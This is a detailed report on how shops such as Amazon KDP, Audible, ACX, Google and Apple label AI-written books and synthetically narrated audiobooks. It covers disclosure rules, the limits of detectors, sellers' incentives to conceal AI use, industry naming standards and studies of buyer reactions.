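# Labelling AI-narrated and AI-generated works in creative marketplaces

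## What an AI label says, who attaches it and when a seller has reason to be honest

An AI label is a notice to buyers that an AI system made all or part of a work. Shops and platforms for books, audiobooks, games, music and pictures now receive many works made wholly or partly with generative AI, software that turns a written request into text, speech, images or sound. They earn commission whether or not a work was made with AI, and they have no common practice about telling buyers. Some ask sellers about AI use and print the answer on the product page, some ask but do not publish the answer, and some use software to check uploads for AI work. Buyers want to know what they are paying for, and writers and artists who work without AI want buyers to be able to tell the difference. Sellers who use AI expect a label to reduce their sales.

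A reader who opens the Amazon page of a self-published romance novel finds a cover, a description, a star rating, a few sample pages and perhaps a short audiobook sample. The reader can't tell from competent prose or a pleasant voice whether a person wrote the book or read it aloud. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between 2023 and early 2026. In 20% of them, the software flagged more than a quarter of the text. Those books sold worse than the rest and made up only about 12% of sales. None of the 14,419 novels came with any disclosure to buyers about whether it contained AI text. The author's name is little help either, since one writer, "Coral Hart", reportedly published more than 200 romances in a year under 21 pen names.

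### Four places a label can come from

The simplest source of an AI label is the seller. A self-declaration is a statement by the seller or uploader about AI use, usually given as an answer on an upload form. The platform records the answer and may or may not show it to buyers. For example, the *Content Guidelines* of Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), require uploaders to inform Amazon of AI-generated text, images or translations. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) borrows a distinction from signalling theory that applies here. A self-declared label is a "conventional" signal, which is reliable only as far as somebody enforces it, whereas other signals are reliable because faking them takes a lot of money or effort.

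A detector is software that takes a finished text, sound or picture and estimates from the work itself whether an AI made it, giving a verdict or a score. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran their novels chapter by chapter through a commercial detector called Pangram, which split each chapter into windows of text and classified each one. A book's score was the percentage of windows that Pangram did not class as human-written. Percentages from other products can mean other things. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists several readings of "98% AI-generated", among them the probability that AI wrote the piece, the fraction of the text that looks like AI work, and a raw model score rescaled to resemble a probability.

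The company behind a generator can also mark a file when it is created. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the output. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of how it was made and edited, as in the C2PA standard (Content Credentials). Anyone with the matching software can detect the watermark or read the record. A missing mark proves little, because the generator may never have added one or a platform may have removed it. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard marks received a label.

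A human-made certificate is a mark that a person, not an AI, created the work. The creator submits a statement, sometimes with evidence, and receives a badge. The badge's worth depends on the certifier, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe a persistent problem with certifiers who collect fees from the people they certify. Bond issuers, for example, choose and pay their own rating agencies, which gives the agencies a motive to rate generously. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out that certifying some goods also lowers the average quality of the uncertified ones, which can drive good producers out of the market. If a novelist writes every word but skips the badge, buyers would then group the novel with machine-written books.

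### The line, the audience and the consequence

A labelling scheme has to define which works count as AI-made. Most rules separate AI-generated content, which an AI produced, from AI-assisted content, which a human produced with an AI's help in planning, editing or correcting. KDP's distinction depends on who made the first draft. Content from an AI tool is AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", while text that an author writes after brainstorming with a tool, or writes and then has a tool refine, is AI-assisted and need not be declared. So an author must declare a chatbot's chapter even after rewriting nearly every sentence, but need not declare a human draft in which a chatbot polished nearly every sentence, though the two chapters may read much the same.

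That makes the rule hard to enforce, because it concerns how a work was made and a detector can examine only the finished text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on academic abstracts that a language model had only lightly edited. Pangram flagged about 80% of them, and GPTZero, another widely used detector, flagged about half. Changing Pangram's threshold within the middle range did not stop it from flagging light edits. Detectors do better on wholly AI-written text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both products very rarely gave human essays a plain "AI" verdict, but GPTZero's false positive rate (the share of human-made works that a detector wrongly flags) rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted. A platform can therefore enforce a ban on undeclared AI-written novels with some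 confidence, but it has no comparable tool for distinguishing AI generation from AI assistance.

Creators worry that a yes-or-no label lumps small uses of AI with large ones. One of LeeYouk's interviewees, who made finance posts for Instagram, used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout but did not disclose it, expecting viewers to assume that AI had made the entire post. The same ambiguity affects surveys. In BookBub's *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, which surveyed 1,229 authors, 45% said that they used generative AI, and 74% of those users did not tell readers. The most common use was research, at 81% of users, followed by marketing material and outlining. KDP's rule would exempt the research and the outlining, so the 74% figure does not show how many authors were hiding machine-written books. Some authors objected to the question: "Honestly it's no one's business if I use AI."

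Schemes also differ in who sees the label. It can be shown to buyers on the product page, given only to the platform, or embedded in the file, where only software reads it. KDP's guidelines require authors to inform Amazon but contain no promise to inform readers. A declaration that only the platform sees may help it count and police AI works, but cannot influence what readers buy.

A label may simply inform buyers, or it may also let them filter out AI works, or lead the platform to remove a work from recommendations or reduce what the seller earns. It matters a good deal whether the platform attaches these consequences to using AI or to lying about it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) lists removal, downranking, demonetisation and account sanctions as penalties for sellers whom a platform catches concealing AI. If the platform also downranks works whose sellers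 disclose AI use, sellers have less reason to be honest.

### Why silence does not give a seller away

A well-known economic argument holds that none of these arrangements should be necessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out separately in 1981, and Dranove and Jin give its steps. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out. Buyers then know that every silent seller has something worse, so the second-best seller gains by disclosing too, then the third. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst seller stays silent and buyers correctly take silence to mean the lowest quality. If buyers prefer novels written by humans, authors who write their own books would all say so, and buyers could infer that the remaining novels were not human work.

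The argument holds only if disclosure is free and buyers can verify it. Buyers cannot verify a work's origin, even after the sale. Economists use the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even by using it. A reader who finishes a novel knows whether it was enjoyable but still does not know who wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reviews the evidence on how well people can tell. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people told AI-written self-descriptions from human ones 50–52% of the time, and in other work training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models daily for writing are an exception and do well on non-fiction, but most buyers of romance novels are presumably not in that group. Since buyers cannot check, a dishonest seller can say "I wrote this myself" as easily as an honest one, and the honest seller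 gains little by saying it.

In Dibia's own study, 38 of 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers were scored as alleging AI authorship. Some reviewers cited solid evidence, such as an author who did not exist. Two others accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and were evidently using "AI-generated" to mean dull prose. Books that drew such accusations ranked no lower than the others (a median bestseller rank of 5.5 against 7.0, a difference well within chance). The comparison covers only bestsellers, though, so it would miss any book that sold poorly because readers suspected AI authorship.

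Unravelling also requires buyers to assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing, and many do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple disclosure game. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. Buyers of novels never get that feedback. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also notes that people assume unlabelled material is human-written. Partial labelling may even help sellers who conceal their use of AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the unmarked ones more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Wu and colleagues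 cite a study of news labels that found no such effect, so its size is uncertain, but neither result suggests that buyers take a missing label as a sign of AI use.

### The seller's condition

If silence is safe, honesty has to pay in some other way. Hart does not disclose AI use because of what Gizmodo's *For Some Reason Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* reports as a "strong stigma". Elizabeth Ann West, whose press publishes only AI-generated novels and puts a disclaimer on their Amazon pages, describes the temptation in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*: "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." A seller who cares only about money will declare AI use when

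L < p × F

where L is the revenue that the label would cost, p is the chance of getting caught after concealing, and F is the cost of getting caught, including lost sales, withheld royalties, a closed account and readers who stop trusting the seller's other books.

Suppose a novelist expects $2,000 from a book without an AI label and $1,500 with one, so L is $500. Getting caught would cost the novelist $3,000, which is F. If the platform catches one in ten sellers who conceal AI use, p × F is $300 and the novelist leaves the label off. If it catches one in five, p × F is $600 and the novelist labels the book.

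Wu and colleagues put the same comparison into a formal model. An AI work earns v without a label. Buyers value a labelled work at a fraction f of that, so a seller who declares earns f × v. A seller who conceals earns v if nobody notices. If the platform notices, it labels the work anyway, buyers apply a further trust discount k, and the seller pays a fine, which leaves f × k × v minus the fine. The loss from declaring, L, is therefore v × (1 − f), and the loss from being caught, F, is v × (1 − f × k) plus the fine. The platform's commission reduces both sides by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

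Adding the missing label does not by itself deter concealment. If a seller who is caught gets only the label, with no fine and no extra distrust, the loss from being caught (F) equals the loss from declaring (L). The expected loss from concealment is p × F, where p is the chance of being caught. This is smaller than L as long as some concealers escape, so a money-minded seller has no reason to declare. If one concealer in ten is caught, F has to be more than ten times L to give that seller a reason.

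Sellers can also avoid AI altogether. When all three strategies are in use in the model, sellers whose buyers mind AI most do the work themselves, those whose buyers mind it least declare it, and those in between conceal it. The platform sets the fine that earns it the most profit. As AI work becomes more valuable, that fine falls, eventually to zero, because every exposure lowers sales on which the platform takes commission. This result is theoretical and assumes that the platform pursues only profit, but it is a reason to doubt that shops will police declarations strictly without outside pressure.

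### How often a flag is right

The chance of getting caught depends largely on detectors, and a detector's advertised accuracy does not tell a platform how far to trust a given flag. Three numbers do: the hit rate h (the share of AI-made works that the detector flags), the false positive rate e, and the AI share of the catalogue a. By Bayes' theorem,

share of flagged works that really are AI-made = (h × a) / (h × a + e × (1 − a))

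Schnell gives the example of a hypothetical detector that correctly flags 95% of AI-made works and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 works are AI-made, it flags 95 of the 100 AI works and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half of the works are AI-made, the same detector flags 4,750 AI works and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags are right. When AI works are rare, there are so many human works that even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

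The false positive rate is easier to measure reliably than the false negative rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran detectors over web pages from before 2022, which predate capable language models, so every flag was a mistake. Two detectors made almost independent mistakes. Both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. If a platform acted only when two such detectors agreed, Schnell's 5% false positive rate would fall to 0.25%. At an AI share of 1%, the proportion of correct flags would rise from 16% to nearly 80%, though the platform would miss somewhat more AI works.

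False positive rates also vary with the writer. Schnell recounts a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have improved since then, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.04% for the version of Pangram they used. But if that rate held for each window of text and the errors were independent, a human-written novel of 300 windows would still have about a one in nine chance of at least one false flag. A cut-off that requires flags on a quarter of the text is therefore much safer than one that requires only a single flag.

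These errors limit how strict a platform can be. A larger F makes more sellers declare, but it also falls on every human creator whom the detector wrongly flags. Wu and colleagues assume that these creators can clear themselves through a free and perfect appeal. A real appeal takes time, and the finished text is not enough to decide it. Flagging works at lower detector scores would raise p instead, but it would also send more human creators into appeals.

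## Audiobooks: naming the synthetic narrator

Audible, Amazon's audiobook shop, labels tens of thousands of audiobooks as synthetically narrated (read by a computer-generated voice) without asking their sellers to declare anything. It can do this because Amazon makes the recordings itself, using a tool called virtual voice that turns self-published e-books into audiobooks. Labels are much less dependable when the recording comes from somewhere else.

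### From e-book to "Virtual Voice"

Amazon KDP's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice*, last updated in October 2026, limits virtual voice narration to Kindle e-books that Amazon has invited, whose author holds the audio rights and whose text is not mainly in the public domain. Amazon KDP's *Audiobooks with virtual voice eligibility and troubleshooting* adds that the book must be in English, Spanish, Italian or French and must not already have an Audible edition. An author therefore cannot use the tool to replace a human recording that Audible sells.

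Amazon KDP's *Getting started with audiobooks with virtual voice* sets out the remaining steps. The novelist clicks a button beside the title, listens to samples and picks a voice, or accepts the default. The price must be between $3.99 and $14.99. An online studio lets the novelist change pauses, speed and pronunciation, or give each chapter a different voice. The audiobook appears in the shop within 72 hours. The service is free for now, and Amazon pays a 40% royalty. Amazon owns the audio file and may change the voice later. It does not let authors advertise these audiobooks through Amazon Ads and, according to the programme's overview page, Amazon KDP's *Beta*, sells them only in the US marketplace.

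Audible's *Listen to titles with virtual voice* states that all titles narrated this way show "Narrator: Virtual Voice" in the narrator field. The shop page for Partow's *Getting Started with Amazon KDP* is typical. It shows "Narrated by: Virtual Voice" below the author's name and the same words on the sample, and a separate notice explains that virtual voice is computer-generated narration. Sellers cannot omit the label, so they do not face the choice between honesty and concealment discussed in the first section.

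The label gives every synthetic voice the same name, so a listener who enjoyed one cannot look up its other books. Searching for "virtual voice" brings up AI-narrated titles, but TechSpot's *40,000 AI-narrated audiobooks flood Audible, dividing authors and listeners* reported complaints that listeners could not filter them out. The label also covers only the voice. Amazon separately requires authors to tell it when a book's text is AI-written, but listeners cannot learn this from the narrator field.

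The Romance Studio's *Audible Embraces AI Future with Narration and Translation Services for Publishers* (2025) gives the latest count, more than 60,000 virtual voice titles. Audible's chief executive, Bob Carrigan, loosely put the catalogue at a million titles that year, which would make about 6% of it synthetically narrated.

### Replicas of real narrators

A voice replica is a synthetic voice modelled on a particular narrator with that person's permission. Publishers Weekly reported that Audible began testing replicas in September 2024 on ACX (Audiobook Creation Exchange), its marketplace where authors hire narrators. According to ACX's *Voice Replica Beta Help for Producers*, an invited narrator records scripts for about two and a half hours and approves the finished voice some weeks later. The narrator then decides, title by title, whether to audition with the replica. Software generates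 the audition in about 30 seconds. If the author chooses the replica, the narrator corrects its pronunciation and pacing instead of reading the book aloud.

Author and narrator can agree on a fee per finished hour of audio or share the royalties. ACX's *Voice Replica Production FAQ for rights holders* gives two sets of royalty rates. Under the older set, the author receives 30% and the narrator 10%, whereas with virtual voice the author would receive the whole 40%. The author therefore gives up a quarter of the royalty in exchange for a recognisable voice and a professional's corrections.

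The narrator field then reads, for example, "Narrated by Jane Smith's voice replica". ACX tells narrators that this credit helps fans find everything in a favourite voice and is a selling point for authors. Narrators and authors therefore both have a reason to want the label, which is rare among AI labels. The novelists in the first section who concealed their use of chatbots expected that disclosure would only reduce their sales.

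### Can an author upload an AI recording?

An author may prefer to make the recording with another company's software, but guides for authors disagree about whether ACX will accept the recording. Among those that say it will, Prosely's *How to publish an AI-generated audiobook on Audible* says ACX changed its rules in 2024 to permit AI narration if the author discloses it, while Vois' *Meeting ACX Audiobook Requirements With AI-Generated Voices* dates the change to 2023.

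ACX's own pages contradict both and show that ACX now accepts AI narration only with Audible's permission. In 2021, ACX required a human narrator and refused text-to-speech outright. Its current rules, which the software vendor Narration Box dates to 15 April 2026, still require a human narrator "unless otherwise authorized" and prohibit unauthorised text-to-speech, AI or automated recordings. They also state that Audible is working to accept synthetic narration made with outside tools, but give no date.

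Under a ban of this kind, an author who tells ACX about an unauthorised AI recording cannot sell it there, so the revenue lost by declaring (L in the first section's inequality) is everything the audiobook would have earned on Audible. If the author says nothing, the recording may go on sale under a human name, with no AI label. A hired narrator may also deceive the author. ACX advises authors not to pay a narrator whom they suspect of using text-to-speech without authorisation, which leaves authors to do much of the detection themselves by listening.

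Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that Audible would also offer selected publishers more than 100 AI voices, with either Audible or the publisher running the production. Audible's (2025) announcement does not mention labels, and The Romance Studio noted that Audible had not confirmed that these titles would carry any. Audible promises a "Virtual Voice" credit for "all audiobooks with virtual voice", but it isn't clear whether that term includes the publishers' recordings.

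### A shared vocabulary, and the 10% rule

The US Audio Publishers Association's *AI Narration Naming Guidelines for audiobooks* (2024), written with the UK's Audio Publishers Group, are a voluntary industry standard for recordings from any source. They distinguish two kinds of voice. An "AI Voice" is a synthetic voice built from samples of many unidentified speakers. An "Authorized Voice Replica" (the text also uses "Authorized Replica Voice") imitates a specific person under licence, such as a dead author whose estate has agreed to the use of archive recordings. The guidelines reserve the word "cloning" for imitation without permission.

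A publisher should use one of these terms if it intended a synthetic voice to stand in for a human narrator in all or part of the book. If AI supplied only a small part of the production or was used during post-production, the publisher "should consider" the label when AI tools created more than 10% of a voice.

If a publisher repairs 40 minutes of misread lines in a ten-hour human recording with a synthetic copy of the narrator's voice, the synthetic share is under 7% and the publisher need not label anything. If the repairs total 70 minutes, the publisher should consider a label. But if the publisher planned to give one character's 40 minutes of dialogue to a synthetic voice, the intention test seems to call for a label even though the share is still under 7%. The guidelines do not specify whether the percentage refers to running time or words. Like KDP's distinction between AI-generated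 and AI-assisted text, the rule depends on facts about production that only the producer knows.

The guidelines make the publisher responsible for the label in most cases. The publisher enters it in ONIX, the standard format publishers use to send product data to shops. Each contributor to a book has an ONIX entry, and a synthetic narrator's entry contains the role "read by" (code E07), a code for the type of voice, and a name. Codes 05, 06 and 07 mean a synthesised voice that is male, female or neutral, and code 08 means a synthesised voice based on a human actor. A shop that receives code 05 with the name Amir should print "Amir (AI Voice)" in the narrator line. For code 08 with the name Jane Smith, it should print "Jane Smith (Authorized Voice Replica)".

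### Where the label drops out

The label can disappear at any point along this route. A publisher may omit the code, by mistake or on purpose, or its software may have no field for it. Publishers that do not use ONIX have to send the same information in a spreadsheet or in each shop's own format. A distributor may fail to pass it on. Each shop then decides whether to import the code and what to display. If a shop doubts a label, the guidelines recommend asking the publisher, which is also the source of the label.

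A shop that imported the narrator's name but ignored the code would mislead listeners more than one that dropped both. The guidelines encourage publishers to give the voice's own name as narrator, which is usually an ordinary first name. Listeners who saw "Narrated by Amir" would naturally assume that Amir was a person. If the voice were a replica of Jane Smith's, the shop would credit her with a performance she never gave. Amazon's "Virtual Voice" is less informative, but nobody will mistake it for a human.

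The guidelines also recommend that publishers use only title metadata to tell shops about AI narration, so the audio itself need not carry a notice. ACX already requires audiobooks to open with a spoken credit naming the narrator. A credit for "Amir, an AI voice" would stay with the file wherever it was sold, unless someone cut it out.

The audiobook shop Libro.fm has a policy of never knowingly promoting AI-narrated audiobooks, as quoted by Kozlowski of the website Good e-Reader. But it cannot recognise one "unless indicated by the publisher", so it offers a refund to anyone who bought synthetic narration unknowingly. The refund helps only those buyers who later find out that the narration was synthetic.

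Google Play Books makes recordings itself, as Amazon does, but it lets publishers download the finished file and sell it through other shops under Google's *[Beta] Virtuaaliäänen lukemia äänikirjoja koskevat ohjelmakäytännöt*, the Finnish edition of its policy on auto-narrated audiobooks. The audiobook must also be on sale at Google Play in the same countries, at a price no higher than elsewhere. The policy has detailed rules on prices, previews and refunds, but it does not require publishers to tell buyers in other shops who or what is reading, so the label appears there only if the publisher enters it again.

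Google accepts refund requests within seven days of a sale. It also accepts later requests if an audiobook "does not perform as stated", and Google alone decides whether that is the case. Buyers can listen to a sample first, which lasts half an hour for books of five hours or more. Even a sample that long may not reveal whether the narrator is human.

Apple converts English-language e-books into audiobooks for publishers that hold the audio rights. It recommends fiction and romance and refuses erotica and public-domain titles. Its catalogue used to describe these audiobooks as "narrated by a digital voice based on a human narrator". *AI-Narrated Audiobooks Are Here* (Vincent, 2023) criticised this phrase as ambiguous. A hurried shopper could take "a human narrator" as the main point. The phrase also doesn't fit either of the industry's two terms well, because it suggests that the voice is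 modelled on one person but doesn't name that person.

Spotify was more open than ACX and agreed to accept audiobooks narrated with software from the voice company ElevenLabs, as Weatherbed reported in *Spotify is making it easier to release audiobooks narrated by AI*. The contributors to the naming guidelines include Audible, Kobo, OverDrive and the Swedish streaming service Storytel, but not Google, Apple, Spotify or Libro.fm.

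### What listeners do when they know

*Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on literary audiobooks. The University of Vienna researchers had 500 audiobook listeners each rate four one-minute excerpts, read by professional actors or by AI voices from ElevenLabs. The researchers told some listeners that the voice was AI and told others nothing. Differences between the ratings of AI and human voices were "minute" and were not affected by what listeners believed about the narrator. Listeners' affinity for technology was the strongest predictor of how differently they rated the two, but its effect was weak.

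"Did not moderate" means only that the gap between AI and human ratings stayed about the same whatever people believed. A label could still have lowered the ratings of both kinds of voice equally. The excerpts also lasted only one minute, and a mannerism that goes unnoticed for a minute may grate over ten hours.

*AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* tested the effect of identifying a narrator as AI or human, using a health video rather than an audiobook. Every participant heard the same AI narration. The researchers told some that the narrator was AI, told others that it was human, and did not tell the rest either way. Participants who believed they were hearing a human rated the speaker significantly higher, but ratings of the video showed only a slight trend in the same direction. The label therefore changed opinions of the narrator more clearly than opinions of the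 content. This would matter more for a novel, where listeners partly pay for the performance, than for a public health message.

Only one of the studies asked audiobook listeners about buying, and an interested company paid for it. Spoken, which sells AI narration with a separate voice for each character, commissioned Edison Research to play samples of a science-fiction thriller to 1,005 American fiction listeners in May 2026. Half heard Spoken's version and half heard a single human narrator, and SSRS's *Surprise, many people prefer AI audiobooks, new study finds* confirms that nobody knew beforehand which they were getting. SSRS's *In largest study of its kind, U.S. fiction audiobook consumers rate Spoken* gives the results:

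| Measure | AI, several voices | Human, one voice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable overall | 61% | 53% |
| Rated the narration highly | 66% | 60% |
| Engaged | 58% | 49% |
| Thought the narrator was human | 61% | 65% |
| Would buy, after AI listeners learned the truth | 46% | 49% |

Listeners preferred the AI version for character-driven scenes and the human version for plain exposition. Because the AI version used a full cast of voices and the human read alone, the comparison cannot show how an AI voice does against a human in the same format.

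Spoken called the two buying figures "statistically comparable", a description Hill questioned in *Fiction audiobook consumers prefer AI to human narration… sometimes, in certain ways*. With about 500 people in each group, sampling error alone means the AI version's true figure could be anywhere from about nine points below the human version's to three points above it. A nine-point gap would mean losing nearly a fifth of the buyers. The AI version led by eight points on favourability before listeners learned what it was and trailed by three on purchase afterwards, which suggests that disclosure may have made them less willing to buy. But the two measures come from different questions, and the results don't include how many listeners to the AI version would have bought it without being told.

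No study isolates the effect of an AI label on audiobook purchases. Such a study would need to offer the same recording for sale to some shoppers with the "Virtual Voice" credit and to others without it. Audible's sales figures alone could not show the label's effect, because virtual voice titles differ from the rest of the catalogue in other ways besides narration. They are all self-published, their authors cannot buy Amazon Ads for them, and many had modest sales before they had an audio edition.

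Since 2024, Storytel has let Swedish listeners switch between a book's original human narrator and several AI voices, so they can choose between known alternatives for the same story. ElevenLabs, which supplies the AI voices, reports that nine in ten Storytel customers sometimes abandon a book because of the narrator's voice, which suggests some demand for a choice. *Machines telling stories* (Berglund, 2025) describes a project at Uppsala University that matches the listening logs with surveys of the same people. The project will show which voice people choose when the price is the same, but not how a label affects sales of a book that exists only in a synthetic version.

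### What authors, blind readers and narrators want from the label

Most books have no audio edition. Publishers Weekly's *Kindle Direct Publishing Will Beta Test Virtual Voice-Narrated Audiobooks* reported that only 4% of Amazon's self-published titles had one when the company launched virtual voice, and Carrigan estimated the figure for all books at between 2% and 5%. George Steffanos, an author quoted in TechSpot, prefers human work to AI work but said that his "modest sales" would never pay for a narrator's hours. A blogger in the same report converted an e-book in 52 minutes. For a book like Steffanos's, the synthetic edition doesn't take work from a narrator, but the tool is also available to authors who could have afforded a narrator and now see no need to hire one.

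Blind and partially sighted people were the first to embrace synthetic speech, according to an essay on Scroll.in. They lost out in 2009, when the US Authors Guild blocked the read-aloud function of Amazon's Kindle 2 on the ground that it infringed audiobook rights. Many prominent authors objected because they were concerned about access. Without an AI narrator, a reader who cannot use print would often have no audiobook. A label helps that reader choose a voice, but a shop that hid synthetic titles by default would hide the only audio edition of many books.

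Narrators fear for their livelihood. "[It's] not taken all the jobs. But it's trying to," one told TechSpot's source. They also argue, as ACX once did when it banned text-to-speech in 2021, that listeners choose audiobooks for "the performance of the material, as well as the story". Not all narrators reject the technology. In Publishers Weekly's *The Audiobook Business Learns to Embrace AI*, a publishing panellist recalled that representatives of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA were willing to discuss voice cloning and wanted to know the circumstances and terms. The label serves as a credit for narrators who license a replica of their voice. It can help other narrators by letting listeners find human performances, but checking a line on each product page is a slow way to do that.

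Authors who use AI have reason to want the label close to a sample. In the Edison survey, 31% of listeners said at first that they were likely to try an AI audiobook, but after hearing an excerpt, 65% said they were likely to listen to one made with Spoken's voices. The second question was about a specific product they had just heard, so the rise overstates how much their attitudes to AI audiobooks changed. Still, a listener who filters out synthetic narration never hears the sample. A filter that is off by default would give narrators most of what they want without hiding anything from blind readers. Audible already has the data to build one, at least for virtual voice titles, because it fills in their narrator field itself.

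## Amazon's Kindle store: a disclosure readers do not see

Amazon can label an audiobook "Virtual Voice" because it made the recording. It did not write the e-book, so it has to ask the author whether AI wrote it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) confirm in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that Amazon collects this answer but does not share it with consumers.

### What the uploader declares

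Amazon introduced its AI disclosure rule on 6 September 2023, as The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* reported. The rule covers text, images and translations, and applies only when an author publishes a new book through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) or edits and republishes an old one.

Amazon KDP classes text as AI-generated or AI-assisted according to who wrote the first draft, and it applies the same test to images, including the cover. A novelist who wrote every word but generated the cover art must declare the art. A machine translation counts as AI-generated even after a bilingual editor has corrected it. The exemption for AI-assisted work refers only to text and images, so it is unclear whether a human translator who polishes a draft with a chatbot has to declare anything.

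A frequent uploader writes in Adobe Community's *AI generated images for KDP paperback books* that Amazon asks on its upload form whether any content is AI-generated, and the author answers yes or no. The same user warns that Amazon will probably reject a book if it detects AI images after a "no". If this description is right, a "yes" could mean a wholly machine-written novel or a human-written one with a generated cover.

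Amazon enforces its content guidelines with software and human reviewers. It may ask for more information before a book goes on sale, and it can reject or remove the book. These powers cover every kind of violation, from piracy to misleading descriptions, and the author can appeal. The passage on AI lists no separate penalty for a false answer.

### What changed in 2026

Some publishing blogs report that Amazon became stricter about AI disclosure in 2026. Writeo's *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now*, for example, dates the change to April and describes Amazon removing undeclared AI books without warning and suspending the accounts of repeat offenders.

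Amazon has not changed the wording of the rule. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the live page with 94 archived copies, the oldest from 20 September 2023, and found the same AI section in all of them. Entangled Text sells an AI writing tool, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform*, written when the rule was new, quotes the rule's main requirement in the same words Amazon uses today.

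One early copy of the rule, quoted by Luminare Press (2023), also required authors to "review and edit any AI tool outputs" to confirm that the tool had not drawn on copyrighted works. Amazon's current page asks only that the content comply with its guidelines and with intellectual property rights. Amazon probably cut the sentence in the rule's first two weeks, before the oldest archived copy was made, and Luminare Press was still quoting the original version in November. If so, the only known change to the rule made it less strict.

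Amazon could still be enforcing the same guidelines more strictly, but they do not mention suspending accounts over AI declarations. Its statement in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) refers only generally to detecting and removing books that break the guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not". The reported crackdown in April remains unconfirmed.

Amazon did change the number of new books that an author may publish. In September 2023 it cut the limit to three titles a day, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reports that the limit became ten titles in 2025 and two new titles per format per week on 21 September 2026. An author can therefore publish two novels a week, each as an e-book, a paperback and a hardback. Other published figures are out of date. Rogelberg, for example,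 still gave three a day one week before the latest cut. Amazon has also granted exceptions, and Amazon's *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?* invites authors who expect to create many titles to ask for one.

The new cap of two e-books a week allows 104 a year, about half of the more than 200 romances Coral Hart reportedly produced in one year. Chakrabarty and colleagues put Hart's sales at roughly 50,000 copies, or fewer than 250 per book. A business like that depends on volume, so the cap would hurt it if all 21 of Hart's pen names shared one account. It would barely affect most other prolific users of AI, since even the busiest names in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study published dozens of books a year.

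Other shops limit volume differently. Barnes & Noble Press' *Title Limit for B&N Press Accounts* caps each account at 100 titles on sale, so Hart would need at least three accounts for one year's work. Kobo rejected 45% of the titles people tried to upload, according to Holloway.

A cap works whether or not authors tell the truth, and it needs no detector. However, it delays authors who use no AI and have many older books to reissue, and it gives readers no information about the books that go on sale.

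### How AI novels sell without a label

Because Kindle readers do not see the declarations, sales figures show how AI-written books do when nobody labels them. Chakrabarty and colleagues drew a random sample of self-published genre novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, which had sold almost nothing. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers then sorted the 14,419 novels by how much of the full text the detector Pangram flagged, and compared each group's share of titles with its share of sales up to 90 days after release:

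| Text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average novel in the bottom row earned about half as much as the average novel with no flagged text. But the heavily flagged novels' share of the sample's sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then they made up 31% of the books newly entering the sample's top 25 in each genre. The most successful one took in $643,000 on 80,431 sales, before Amazon's commission. The sample contains only self-published novels released since 2023, so the 20% does not mean that AI wrote a fifth of all the books Amazon sells.

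Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that these books dilute the market, leaving less revenue for each title. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These multiples exaggerate the change, because the sample begins with books released in January 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of novels every quarter, 13 times as many would have been out by the first quarter of 2026, and many of the older ones would have been past their peak sales.

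A fairer comparison counts each book's revenue over the same length of time, 90 days. On that measure, revenue per book rose for the 2024 releases and then fell. Among novels with no flagged text, revenue per book was lower for the 2025 releases than for the 2023 releases in seven of eight genre groups. It rose by 35% in the other group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI use spread latest and least.

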